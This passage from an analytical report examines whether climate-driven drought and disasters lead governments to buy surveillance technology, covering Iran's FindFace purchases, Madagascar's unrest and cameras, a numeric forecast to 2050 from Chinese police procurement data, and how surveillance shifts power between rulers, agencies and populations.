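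They then estimated how likely such a score would have been if the world were 1.3°C cooler. In today's climate, a five-year drought this severe comes about once every four or five years. In the cooler climate, it would have come about once in 250 years according to their detailed results, or two or three times a century according to their summary. Warming made it roughly 50 times more likely, with a range from 10 to more than 800. The analysis uses only weather observations, not climate models, so the exact multiple is very uncertain.

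The drought is due more to heat than to a clear decline in rain. Estimated five-year rainfall was 2.3 per cent lower than in the cooler climate, but the range is from a 9 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that rainfall in the year to September 2025 was 81 per cent below average. That is hard to reconcile with World Weather Attribution's figure of 192 millimetres for the year to June, because a normal year would then have about 1,000 millimetres, far too much for an arid country.

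Policy made the shortage much worse. Farming uses more than 90 per cent of Iran's water, and people pump groundwater faster than it refills. In November 2025 the president warned that without rain the authorities would have to ration water in Tehran and then evacuate the city. Climate Rights International (2025) blamed years of mismanagement as well as the climate.

*Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), an investigation for the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories, describes how Iran acquired FindFace, face recognition software from the Russian company NtechLab. The software can also list the people a target meets. The purchases came to light in March 2026 through contracts leaked from Russian and Iranian companies.

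| Date | Buyer | What the deal covered | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Rasad, an Iranian start-up | Right to operate FindFace in Iran | not given |
| November 2020 | BPO, a front company | Faces in recorded video and images | €80,000 |
| August 2021 | BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin | Live identification from 200 cameras | €180,000 |
| not given | City of Mashhad | Licence without a time limit | €65,000 |

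Sharif University of Technology in Tehran also signed two contracts in 2020. An internal company document confirmed that the Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry used the software.

The drought began in the winter of 2020–21, more than a year after the first licence. Protests over water broke out in the south-western province of Khuzestan in July 2021, a month before the contract for live identification. This timing alone does not show that the protests led to the purchase, because an Iranian company had by then held the rights for two years and BPO had bought its first licence the previous autumn. The protests may have hurried the second contract, though the contracts contain no evidence of this.

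A drought would have to do extraordinary damage to a national budget before a government could not afford software at the prices in the Iranian contracts. The priced contracts total about €325,000, roughly what Zambia spent for every three cameras in its network. This is not a like-for-like comparison, because the Iranian sums cover software, not cameras and command centres.

Iranian officials first used face recognition openly to enforce dress rules, not to deal with shortages. In the summer of 2022 they announced its use in public places, particularly to monitor what women wore. In September Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her hijab, and nationwide protests followed.

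Iran's next major wave of protests began in December 2025 over the cost of living. The drought may have helped raise prices by cutting harvests and increasing farmers' costs, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Early estimates put the death toll on 8 and 9 January 2026 at more than 30,000. CircleID's *Iran expands digital dragnet after crushing protests* reports that some participants received texts saying the authorities had recorded their "presence at illegal gatherings". Researchers and rights groups said the government compiled lists of suspects from phone locations, intercepted online activity and face recognition.

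Researchers disagree about how well Iran's face recognition works. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of "Surveillance and Interception" on Citizens* (December 2025) concluded that full face recognition was still technically out of reach for the government. Research by the group Raaznet, described in Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population*, found that Iran made up for a limited camera network with identity records, phone registrations and informants.

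The leaked contracts and a video from a Tehran metro station show that the software exists in Iran and runs on at least some cameras, but not that it covers the country. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian security researcher, told Abdelilah and Métézeau that he assumed the authorities had used it in January, but nobody could verify this on the ground. He also said that police can upload videos from social media and identify people later. A government with few cameras could therefore still identify protesters from videos other people post.

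### Madagascar: dry rivers, power cuts and a coup

In Madagascar, weather can lead to unrest unusually directly. The country gets about a third of its electricity from hydropower, and its water system needs electricity to run its pumps, so people can lose both power and water when rivers are low.

The *GIEWS Country Brief* (2025) from the FAO, the UN's food agency, reports that rainfall in important rice-growing areas had been below average since November 2024. A good previous harvest had nevertheless eased pressure on rice prices, so the protests that followed were probably not mainly about food. *The State of the World's Human Rights*, Amnesty International's annual survey, links severe droughts in the country that year to climate change.

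The power cuts had several causes. Capmad's *Load shedding* reports that the capital's grid lost about a quarter of its production because of low water and broken generators. Andekaleka, a large hydroelectric plant, was supplying only 40 to 60 of its 120 megawatts. Two other plants together fell 24 megawatts short, and another was under repair. By these figures, Andekaleka accounted for most of the missing power, although broken generators may have caused part of its shortfall. Low water is normal at that time of year, so a well-run utility would have prepared for it. Daily Maverick attributes the shortages to a decade of mismanagement at the state water and electricity company.

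Young people in Madagascar began protesting on 25 September 2025. Security forces killed 22 people and injured more than 100, according to UN figures that the government disputed (Newsday, 2025). President Andry Rajoelina fled after an elite army unit sided with the protesters, and the unit's leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, took power on 14 October. The protests brought down the government in less than three weeks, too little time for it to buy a surveillance system in response.

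Rajoelina's government probably used Predator, spyware that infects phones, before the 2023 election, according to research described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Linked to Madagascar's Government Ahead of Presidential Election*. Spyware helps a ruler track known opponents, but these protests were largely leaderless. It is also little use against an army unit that has changed sides.

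The new rulers mostly used old methods of control. In *From Gen Z revolt to junta control*, wa Nciko (2026) describes searches, arrests and long detention of people connected with the former government. Most of the 2026 budget went to salaries and administration, and very little went to water and electricity.

The government decided to expand video surveillance in July 2026, nine months after the coup. On 21 July ministers revived a military communications office to run the capital's current and future cameras, according to Mandimbisoa R. (2026), *Insécurité : des mesures fortes annoncées, mais toujours après les drames*. They also set up a task force against kidnapping. People had been afraid for weeks because of disappearances and murders, and two victims had just been found dead. The reports don't mention face recognition.

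The details don't support reading this sequence as drought leading to unrest and then to cameras. The stated reason for the cameras was kidnapping and, more importantly, the capital was already due to get 1,200 cameras under an older project. We Are Tech Africa's *Madagascar to Expand Surveillance Camera Project to Other Major Cities* (2024) reports that in June 2024 a minister and the Chinese ambassador discussed extending that project to other cities. Huawei had already installed 69 cameras in the capital for a summit in 2016.

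The system could still serve political purposes. allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026) reports that the presidential decree declaring a day of mourning described the crimes as attempts to disturb the state's political stability, although nobody had identified the culprits. A government that sees kidnapping as a plot against itself has a reason to use its cameras on opponents, though there is no evidence so far that Madagascar's has done so.

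### Severe shocks that brought no new monitoring

Unlike a purchase, which leaves a contract, a decision not to buy usually leaves no record, so it has to be inferred from the absence of a known purchase. That absence is fairly good evidence in a country with open budgets but much weaker evidence in one without them, because a purchase can stay hidden for years. The first Iranian licence took more than six years to become public.

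Floods killed more than 180 people in Germany in July 2021, and climate scientists found that warming had made such heavy rain more likely. The government paid for rebuilding and introduced cell broadcast, which sends a warning to every phone within range of a mast without needing to identify the owners. Germany is a rich democracy where the flood brought little threat of unrest, so the case is better evidence about the effect of disasters themselves on demand for monitoring than about the effect of rulers' fear of unrest.

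Madagascar in 2024 more closely resembles the countries where the link between drought and protest is strongest. Low water and an incident at Andekaleka reduced the electricity supply from August, and the utility went back to rolling power cuts. Crisis24's *Further protests triggered by power cuts, water shortages likely nationwide* (2024) forecast that the resulting protests would continue until at least late December. During an earlier round of shortages, the president had promised more tankers to bring water to the capital, according to Capmad's *Water and Power Cuts*. No new monitoring appears to have followed in 2024, apart from the camera project already under way before August.

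Tankers could not fix the utility, and the crowds had returned by the next September. Shortages have continued in the capital since then. Capmad's *Madagascar* attributes the later water cuts mainly to rapid population growth, together with ageing pipes and power failures. Similar shortages led to a few months of protest in 2024 and a coup in 2025, but no one has traced a surveillance contract to them in either year.

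The Indian state of Maharashtra responded to farmers' drought protests with arrests and internet restrictions, without new equipment. Both measures are quick and cheap, while a camera contract can take months to sign and longer to install. A government facing immediate protests will therefore usually rely on police and internet restrictions.

That delay may be one reason it is so hard to find a clear case in which drought led to protest and then to a purchase of monitoring technology. Chinese police departments bought more face recognition within three months of unrest, but they had local suppliers, money and the support of a national programme. In poorer countries a purchase may come years later, by which time there are several other reasons for it.

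### Displaced people, borders and climate marches

Several writers expect governments to track people displaced by climate change. *For Climate Migration, Tech Should Support Human Security Not Border Security* (2023), from the American think tank New America, describes proposals to do this by combining biometrics, AI models and anonymous mobile phone data. It also reports that border security companies have begun to mention climate change in their marketing.

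Marketing shows what companies want to sell, which may not be why governments buy. A company may talk about climate refugees because it hopes governments are worried about them, or to make a familiar product sound new. New America names no contract in which a government gave climate displacement as its reason for buying a system. It does report that the biggest greenhouse gas emitters spent $33.1 billion on border security between 2013 and 2018, 2.3 times what they spent on climate finance. But those budgets were already large, and the United States had many reasons to build towers on the Mexican border before climate migration was widely debated.

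Border surveillance is also poorly suited to tracking climate displacement because, as New America points out, most of those displaced by climate stay in their own country. Border cameras don't record a farming family that moves from a dry village to the edge of Tehran. To track such families, a government would need identity checks, phone records or a register of aid recipients, which would give it far more control over its own population than a border tower does.

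Early warning may reduce the demand for such tracking. Forecasts of drought and movement can help officials send food or prepare housing before families leave. But New America warns that even good data give no simple way to predict who will move, because conflict, jobs and politics also affect migration. A ministry that buys forecasting software may therefore get alerts that are often wrong and detailed records of people who never moved.

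Police also watch demonstrations about climate policy. A march against oil companies isn't caused by drought the way a protest over dry taps is, so a camera bought for it would be poor evidence that climate stress raises demand. Nobody seems to have documented a police force buying face recognition specifically for climate protesters. Police are more likely to film them with equipment they already have, as Delhi police did at the youth movement's demonstration.

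### The cases side by side

Rio is the only case in which officials clearly built a new system because of a weather disaster, and police began using it much later. In the other cases, the dates suggest plans or motives unrelated to the climate event.

| Case | Link to climate | Unrest or displacement | New monitoring afterwards | Stated purpose and later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro, 2010 | Deadly storm; effect of warming not estimated | No role in the decision | Yes, though the Games might have led to it anyway | Flood response; shares its building with a policing unit by 2026 |
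| Iran, 2020–26 | Strong for the drought | Water protests in 2021; later protests over prices | Software licensed before the drought | Secret purchase; used for dress rules and reportedly on protesters |
| Madagascar, 2025–26 | Low rainfall, plus a failing utility | Protests and a coup | Cameras expanded, but planned by 2024 | Kidnapping; political use not shown |
| Madagascar, 2024 | Low water, plus a plant fault | Protests | None known | Water tankers in an earlier shortage |
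| Germany, 2021 | Good evidence that warming raised the risk | No significant unrest | None known | Phone warnings that identify nobody |
| Maharashtra | Drought; effect of warming not estimated | Farmers' protests | None known | Arrests and internet restrictions |
| Border systems | Climate used in marketing | Displacement, mostly within countries | No contract traced to climate | Migration control |

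## A forecast to 2050

Rio, Iran and Madagascar offer little proof that climate stress has led governments to buy surveillance systems, but much of the warming people worry about is still to come. Nobody seems to have directly forecast its effect on surveillance. Several groups have forecast its effect on conflict, and combining their estimates with how Chinese police respond to unrest gives a rough figure for surveillance purchases.

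### Eleven experts and the intelligence agencies

Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, asked 11 scholars how further warming would affect the risk of conflict. This is the Stanford study in which experts put climate's share of past conflict risk at 3 to 20 per cent. The researchers chose scholars who had reached different conclusions about climate and conflict, including Burke and Buhaug, who had taken opposite sides in the dispute over pooling. They interviewed each scholar for six to eight hours, then brought the group together for two days, after which some changed their answers.

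On average, the experts judged that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of conflicts to date. They gave a 13 per cent chance that warming of about 2°C above pre-industrial levels would substantially raise the risk of conflict compared with today's climate. They gave a 26 per cent chance for warming of about 4°C, with individual answers ranging from 10 to 50 per cent.

The 13 per cent is the chance of a substantial rise in conflict risk, not the size of the rise. The experts used "substantial" to mean severe and widespread impacts, and they counted longer or deadlier wars as well as new ones. They considered only organised armed conflict within countries, which excludes most protests.

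They also assumed that societies would stay at today's level of development. That probably makes the forecast too gloomy for countries that grow richer, since the experts ranked low development and weak states among the most important causes of conflict. They ranked climate low and were less certain about its influence than about that of any other cause. They gave a 67 per cent chance that investment in preventing conflict could reduce the climate-related part of the risk, falling to 57 per cent at 4°C.

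The experts' answer for 2°C of warming is the relevant one for 2050. The US National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021) expected warming to pass 2°C around mid-century. Germany's *National Interdisciplinary Climate Risk Assessment* (2025), by three research institutes and the foreign intelligence service, puts current warming at 1.3°C and the recent rate at around 0.3°C per decade. At that rate, the world would reach 2°C in the late 2040s. The German assessment expects about 2.7°C under current policies. Linear interpolation between the experts' two answers gives about an 18 per cent chance of a substantial rise at 2.7°C, but the world would reach that level well after 2050.

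The intelligence assessments agree on the direction of the effect but give no comparable probabilities. The National Intelligence Council expected more instability, and possibly internal conflict, in developing countries, but had only low to moderate confidence in what the physical effects of climate change would mean for security. The *National Interdisciplinary Climate Risk Assessment* projects that climate change will worsen conflict mainly in countries with low incomes and fast-growing populations, partly through failed harvests and jumps in world food prices.

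American intelligence agencies have since stopped discussing climate change in their annual public threat report. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) reported the first omission. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, found that this year's edition came closest to discussing it in one sentence about extreme weather driving migration, particularly in Central America. She attributes the omission to politics and notes that the same report warned about climate during Trump's first term. The omission is poor evidence about 2050 because the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026) mainly covers threats over the next year.

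The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Climate Change and Global Conflict* (2026) reports that a panel of scholars agreed that climate can amplify existing political and economic stresses. But they warned that the evidence comes from particular places over short periods and gives little guidance about long-term global trends.

### Multiplying the links

*Attributing excess conflict risk in Syria to anthropogenic climate change* (Hsiang and Burke, 2025) sets a precedent for multiplying estimates from separate studies. It combined existing findings to estimate how much climate change had added to Syria's risk of conflict in 2010. Hsiang and Burke found a discernible effect that was unlikely to account for most of the risk. They argue that a formal calculation guards against both exaggerating and dismissing the role of climate.

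The same approach works for surveillance. Group conflict is projected to rise by 4.9 to 9.8 per cent by 2050, according to the latest pooled estimate. The other numbers come from the study of Chinese police purchases. Each quarter, the average prefecture had 2.419 unrest events (standard deviation 18.49) and its police signed 1.691 facial recognition contracts (standard deviation 3.476). One standard deviation more unrest led to between 0.20 and 0.377 standard deviations more contracts.

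| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in unrest by 2050 | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Additional events per prefecture per quarter | 0.119 | 0.237 |
| The same, in standard deviations of unrest | 0.0064 | 0.0128 |
| Effect of one standard deviation of unrest on contracts | 0.20 | 0.377 |
| Rise in contracts, in standard deviations | 0.0013 | 0.0048 |
| Additional contracts per prefecture per quarter | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
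| Rise in contracts | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Across all 344 prefectures, this adds 6 to 23 contracts a year to about 2,330. The rise is about 0.5 per cent using the middle of the conflict range and the median weather-based estimate of 0.241.

The result is small because unrest is uneven. The purchase coefficient is for a prefecture with 18.5 more events than usual, but a 10 per cent rise on an average of 2.4 events is only a quarter of an event. Each 1 per cent rise in unrest therefore brings 0.05 to 0.10 per cent more contracts. Even if unrest doubled everywhere, police would buy only 5 to 10 per cent more. By the same arithmetic, China would still have bought at least 90 per cent as much facial recognition with no unrest.

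This also makes the dispute over the conflict estimate less important. Even the much larger temperature estimate from 2013, which implies 26 to 53 per cent more group conflict by 2050, would raise purchases by only 1.4 to 5.4 per cent.

### One very bad quarter

A single crisis has a much larger effect on one prefecture. If a drought emptied its reservoirs and led to 18.5 more protests, demands and threats than usual in a quarter, its police would sign 0.7 to 1.3 additional contracts in the next quarter, or 41 to 77 per cent of the average number.

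If the whole effect of climate on unrest came in crises of this size, each prefecture would have one more every 20 to 39 years, or roughly 9 to 18 more a year across China. The national total would still rise by only 0.3 to 1 per cent, because the calculation assumes that 18 events in one quarter have the same effect as one event in each of 18 quarters. The additional equipment would go where the crises happened, so a few cities would buy a lot more because of climate and most would buy nothing more.

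A crisis could have a larger effect if it frightened the national government. The study compares prefectures with each other within the same quarter, so it can't detect purchases that Beijing orders everywhere at once. China's current camera upgrades came from such an order, after violent attacks that had no known link to the weather. If there were a one in ten chance that a climate disaster would prompt a national programme, and the programme raised purchases by 20 per cent, expected purchases would rise by 2 per cent, at least double the figure from the multiplication. These numbers are invented, but they show why rare, large crises should matter more to a forecast than the average drought.

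The experts' 13 per cent is consistent with the pooled estimate, which describes an average response to ordinary bad weather, while the experts were asked about a severe outcome. Both could be right if climate usually adds a little conflict and occasionally adds a great deal.

### What the multiplication assumes

The 0.3 to 1 per cent depends on several assumptions, and some of them could be badly wrong.

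The calculation uses group conflict as a proxy for protest. This may be reasonable for heat, since the African data on protests and riots suggest a similar effect per standard deviation. Drought might matter more, since the early African rainfall study found far larger increases in unrest of all kinds. But weather alone did not strongly predict unrest in China, so the link from weather to unrest could be close to zero there. The International Growth Centre warns that results in this field change dramatically with choices such as whether researchers count protests or civil wars.

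It also assumes that effects are linear, although the El Niño research found weak evidence of a drought threshold. If people cope until the wells fail and then revolt, the average from mild years will understate the effect of severe ones. But Burke and colleagues say their projection leaves out future adaptation, such as policies with no historical precedent, so better irrigation or wider cash transfers could make the true rise smaller.

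The forecast then has to assume that every other state responds as China does, although few others have the suppliers and money to buy within three months of a protest. Trade data offer a partial check. Unrest seems to explain about a tenth of the deals that autocracies and weak democracies make with Chinese firms, so if those deals rose by 4.9 to 9.8 per cent, the total would rise by 0.5 to 1 per cent. This agrees with the estimate based on China, which is encouraging, but both studies used the same automated news database and had some of the same authors, so they could easily share an error.

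The forecast also assumes that prices and technology stay as they were between 2013 and 2019, but both have already changed. The invented example of a ruler with five cities showed that cheaper monitoring can either increase or reduce the effect of a drought. The coefficient also covers only facial recognition. Officials who can search millions of messages with a language model may respond to a bread riot by buying that software instead of cameras, or by using software they already have.

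The forecast's largest omission may be the ways climate stress could raise demand without causing unrest. According to Beraja and colleagues, the 52 autocracies and weak democracies in the trade data made an average of 8.5 surveillance deals each over 14 years, or about 32 a year in total. A 1% increase would add about one deal every three years. If floods and storms led one of those governments to buy an emergency system with face recognition every three years, the effect of disasters would match the highest estimate for unrest. Rio's operations centre shows that a disaster can lead to such a purchase, though the city added the police tools much later.

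### Saturation

If a government was going to buy its first system anyway, climate stress can only bring the purchase forward, as in the earlier example of a flood. The same thing happens across a whole market.

Suppose 100 cities have no system today, and each city without one has a 10 per cent chance of buying one each year. Now suppose climate stress raises that chance to 11 per cent, a much larger effect than the multiplication gives. The table shows how many cities would own a system.

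| Years from now | Without more climate stress | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 3.7 |
| 24 (2050) | 92.0 | 93.9 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 0.5 |

The gap between cities with and without climate stress is widest after about nine years, then closes as the cities without it catch up. On average, climate stress brings the first purchase forward by 11 months. If it raised the yearly chance of a first purchase by only 1 per cent, from 10 to 10.1 per cent, the purchase would come about five weeks earlier.

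The timing of climate change further weakens the argument that it will drive demand. At the pace of adoption in Feldstein's index, every country would have some form of AI surveillance by about 2033. If the effect of climate on unrest grows evenly from now until 2050, less than a third of it will have occurred by 2033. The pressure would therefore be strongest after almost every country had made its first purchase.

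The amount that governments buy is further from saturation. A country with one pilot project could still install a hundred times as many cameras. China had the world's largest network and is still replacing its equipment, so owning a system doesn't end demand. A government that owns everything it wants can also tighten control during a drought by using it more, for instance by adding farmers' leaders to a watch list. This would not appear in procurement records because it needs no new contract.

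### Against baseline growth

More than half of the deals in the trade data were made in the last four of the 14 years. If growth was steady, the yearly number of deals rose by more than 15 per cent a year. At 15 per cent, the market would grow by 1 per cent in about four weeks and by 0.3 per cent in about a week. By this measure, the rise in unrest from climate change up to 2050 would add as much to the market as one to four weeks of ordinary growth.

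Growth of 15 per cent a year can't continue until 2050, since it would multiply the market by about 29. But even if growth slows to 3 per cent a year, the climate effect would equal only one to four months of market growth.

Uncertainty about baseline growth is far larger than this climate effect. Forecasts that assume 3 and 4 per cent annual growth differ by about 26 per cent by 2050. An observer in 2050 who saw more surveillance than expected could not tell from the total whether climate had contributed. Only comparisons between places with and without severe shocks could show that.

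### Three kinds of state

Countries differ widely from the average, so separate forecasts for three groups are more useful. The probabilities in the table are judgements based on the evidence so far, not published estimates, and another reader could reasonably choose figures ten percentage points away from the larger ones. The first forecast for each group uses the same threshold, a rise of at least 5 per cent above baseline growth by 2050 from all the climate routes together, which is five times the top of the multiplied range.

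| Group | Forecast | Probability (own judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Rich autocracies | Climate stress raises purchases by at least 5% | 5% |
| Poor, climate-exposed states | Climate stress raises purchases by at least 5% | 25% |
| Poor, climate-exposed states | By 2035, one signs a contract above $20 million for a system that can identify people, giving a recent climate disaster as the reason | 65% |
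| Poor, climate-exposed states | By 2035, documents trace one purchase to protests over a drought or water shortage | 30% |
| Mature democracies | Climate stress raises purchases by at least 5% | 10% |
| Mature democracies | By 2035, police in one routinely identify people with cameras or drones first bought to detect fires or floods | 60% |

**Rich autocracies** such as China and the Gulf monarchies already buy most of the surveillance technology they want, and they are better able to protect themselves from climate change. The National Intelligence Council expected China to have the money and technology to limit the damage, and judged that Saudi Arabia was moderately exposed with some ability to adapt. Climate stress is unlikely to be the reason either country buys more surveillance technology.

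Falling oil income is the main reason for doubt about the forecast for the Gulf. More than 20 countries earn over half of their export revenue from fossil fuels, and the Council warned that a decline in this revenue would strain Middle Eastern governments as heat and drought worsened. Unemployed citizens might protest more, but governments would have less to spend on monitoring them. The national programme after a disaster is the main reason for doubt about the forecast for China.

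Researchers could test the forecast using Chinese procurement records and the year-long measure of drought suggested earlier. Northern China is a good place to look because it has high climate risk but little armed conflict, according to the Climate-Conflict-Vulnerability Index, a new database described in *Let the climate wars begin* (Klement, 2026). Purchases vary so much from quarter to quarter that a test on records of this size could probably detect only a rise of at least 10 to 15 per cent. A rise that large within two years of a drought, with no matching fall later, would count strongly against the forecast. A result near zero would support it without proving that the effect is below 5 per cent.

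Climate stress is most likely to matter in **poor, climate-exposed states**. The National Intelligence Council named 11 countries of particular concern, including Pakistan, Iraq, Haiti, Honduras and Myanmar, and also flagged Central Africa and the small Pacific islands. It expected people leaving failing farms to add to the population of city slums, and droughts to interrupt power stations that need cooling water. *AIRCC-Clim* (2021), a tool for regional climate projections, projects that parts of South Asia and the Middle East and much of Central America are likely to combine large populations with large changes in climate by 2050.

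Many of these governments own little AI surveillance, so one contract can be a large increase. About half of the 25 per cent probability reflects the experts' 13 per cent chance of a substantial rise in conflict risk, since a doubling of unrest would raise purchases by 5 per cent or more. The other half covers purchases for disasters and displacement, which nobody has measured. Droughts also cut revenue, and many of these states will probably have bought systems before the worst shocks arrive, so the probability isn't higher.

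The forecast that a contract will name a disaster is much safer, because it needs only one example and officials have good reason to advertise a rescue system. Sellers' press releases, loan documents and procurement notices would reveal such a contract. If none appears by the end of 2035, the disaster route is weaker than Rio's history suggests. Proof that a drought protest led to a purchase is harder to find, since interior ministries rarely publish their reasons. Finding it would probably take leaked files like the ones from Iran, or a court case.

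The local African procurement records mentioned earlier could test the overall effect of climate stress. Places with high climate risk and little armed conflict would be especially useful, and according to Klement the index puts West Africa and much of Indonesia in that category. If they buy no faster than less exposed places with similar incomes, climate exposure alone adds little to demand. A clear rise in purchases after shocks that lasted at least five years would support the view that climate stress raises demand.

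**Mature democracies** showed no rise in Chinese deals during years of unrest, so protest over climate stress will probably add almost nothing to demand there. Disasters are a more likely reason to buy. The *National Interdisciplinary Climate Risk Assessment* reports that land around the Mediterranean is warming 20 per cent faster than the global average and that wildfires there are increasing. Chatham House's *Wildfires and extreme heat show climate change is now Europe's biggest security threat* (2026) argues that Europe is increasingly vulnerable to arson attacks and calls for a security-based response to climate change.

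That framing affects what governments buy. Cameras can detect smoke without collecting information about people, but police searching for an arsonist need to know who was near the forest. A fire service could share its drones with the police for that purpose after one bad summer. Such reuse is therefore highly probable in this forecast, though its effect on total purchases is likely to be small.

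The US federal government is unlikely to cite climate as a reason for buying anything while its intelligence agencies avoid the word. The only sentence about weather in this year's threat assessment concerns migration, so any effect of climate stress on US demand would probably appear in border systems, where spending was already high.

European tenders usually state what a system is for, and data protection authorities sometimes publish decisions about later changes of use. These records could show whether a network bought for fires or floods ends up identifying people. If audits in 2035 find that the cameras still only detect smoke and rising water, the forecast of reuse is wrong. If tenders that cite climate hazards make up more than 5 per cent of all spending on systems that can identify people, the 10 per cent estimate for total purchases is probably too low, unless the same agencies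 had planned to buy the equipment anyway.

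## What more surveillance would do to the distribution of power

Climate stress will probably add little to the surveillance governments buy, perhaps 0.3 to 1 per cent through unrest. But even a small addition could matter if surveillance shifts power in ways that are hard to undo. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could make a ruler almost impossible to remove. The systems governments own today are far weaker than that, but they already affect who has power over whom.

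### Rulers and populations

Surveillance mainly helps rulers against their own people, because it makes protest organisers easier to find. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) studied how dictatorships use the internet, social media and AI to control citizens, with methods ranging from internet shutdowns to face recognition. Dictatorships that relied more on these methods had a lower risk of protest. This fits the Chinese police data, where weather conducive to unrest increased it less in places with more police AI.

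The same dictatorships also used more torture and imprisonment. Beraja suggested to Olvera that autocracies with better technology may look less violent, because they can stop unrest before it happens. Both could be true, since a government that finds organisers early may shoot at fewer crowds but imprison more people.

There is fairly good evidence that surveillance reduces protest, but people in heavily monitored countries still protest. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown. They accept that dissent might have risen even more without it. The count could also have risen because observers have become better at finding protests.

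How much power rulers gain from surveillance depends partly on whether a court can stop them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's cameras identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour, finding that mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards violates privacy. Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before, so the ruling matters more in countries that still do.

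### Security agencies and the rest of the state

Security agencies gain staff, money and information about other officials. Rio's policing unit has almost tripled its staff. A Taiwanese defence institute, cited in Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), estimated that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance", its term for keeping public order, in 2019. That was about 12 per cent more than its official military budget. But such spending had already exceeded the military budget in some earlier years since 2009, so AI can't be the main explanation. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, says it is unclear whether AI has made stability maintenance cheaper.

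Information about officials may matter more than money. Dictators have good reason to fear people inside their own governments. Frantz and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese censors often leave complaints about local corruption online so that the leadership can monitor local officials. This monitoring strengthens the central government against the provinces.

Local officials can also use the systems for their own ends. In 2022 savers in Henan province rushed to withdraw money from rural banks after a corruption scandal. China was then using a phone-based "health code" to control COVID-19, and a red code could stop its holder from travelling. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, local officials reportedly turned savers' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

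It is harder to say whether a secret police force gains power over the ruler. An agency that can read ministers' messages could blackmail them or help to overthrow the leader. But AI also lets a ruler manage with a smaller agency. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI systems, if rulers can control them, don't build independent power bases as human officials do. The evidence is individual cases and plausible reasoning, with no measurement of whether agencies or rulers usually gain more power.

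### Supplier countries and importers

In most importing countries, the government that buys the system probably gains the most power. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens, according to a figure Frantz and colleagues cite. A country of 50 million people would need about 760,000 spies to match that ratio. Few governments could recruit and train that many people, but many can buy cameras and teach a small group of officials to use them. Carrozza and colleagues therefore expect AI to help aspiring autocrats more than established ones, who already have dense networks of informants.

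The supplier country gains sales and potentially influence, because the buyer can come to depend on it for repairs, software updates and expertise. Once a government has connected a camera network to the national identity database, even a new government that dislikes the network will find it hard to remove. Olvera reports that more than 70 per cent of Huawei's "safe city" agreements from 2009 to 2018 were with countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free". Autocratic governments may trust China with their data more than they trust the United States, so some of this dependence may be a choice.

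There seems to be no well-documented case of a supplier government winning a dispute by threatening to switch off another country's cameras. Importers depend on suppliers for money and maintenance, but the idea that this gives suppliers political leverage is an inference. Importers can also limit their dependence. The Iranian city of Mashhad bought a FindFace licence without a time limit, and many governments choose among suppliers from several countries. A ministry can also download an open AI model, which anyone can run and the developer can't take back. Many of these models come from Chinese firms, though, and outsiders may struggle to check them for hidden constraints.

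### Climate-exposed and less exposed countries

The countries that suffer most from climate change mostly import their surveillance systems, and the main sellers and lenders are richer countries. A government that borrows $85 million towards a $100 million camera network, at 3 per cent interest over 15 years, owes about $7 million every year, including years when drought has cut its tax revenue and the money would do more good repairing wells.

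People who need to protest to get help may lose the most. If police can break up a march about dry taps before it grows, the government has less reason to fix the water supply, and the next drought does more harm. This prediction follows from the theory that rulers offer relief to prevent revolt, but the studies of surveillance haven't tested it. Border technology could also make it harder for people to leave for a safer country.

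### Could a regime become nearly permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan noted in a chapter on totalitarianism, excerpted on the economics website Econlib in 2005, that the main totalitarian regimes had been short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China began to loosen its controls after Mao's death. Caplan asked whether such regimes are bound to fail or whether the world was lucky.

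Advanced AI gives a reason to suspect luck. In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rulers make concessions largely because they fear protest and revolt.
2. AI makes it much cheaper to find organisers and stop protest early.
3. AI can replace the police, soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.
4. AI can also protect a regime from rivals within the government and from the death of its leader.
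5. A regime with sufficiently advanced AI could therefore stay in power almost indefinitely, unless a foreign power defeated it.

The African evidence on riots suggests that rulers make concessions out of fear of revolt. Frantz and colleagues present evidence that mass protest has become the most frequent and destabilising threat to modern dictatorships. But the Nazi regime fell to foreign armies, and the deaths of Stalin and Mao changed the Soviet Union and China without a popular revolt. A ruler who stopped every protest would remove a major threat but still face others.

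Kulveit and colleagues argue that states also serve their people because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. They compare a future state funded by AI profits to an oil state, which can pay off its elites and army with little taxation, so it has less need to listen to citizens. That would weaken the people's position even if they could still protest. But this scenario requires AI to do a large share of a country's work, which is a much bigger change than adding software to cameras.

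**The cost of stopping protest.** There is good but limited evidence for this premise. Software can search footage or sort posts with far fewer people than the Stasi needed, and the studies of dictatorships and Chinese police both found an effect on protest. But the effect in China was moderate and fell far short of stopping protest.

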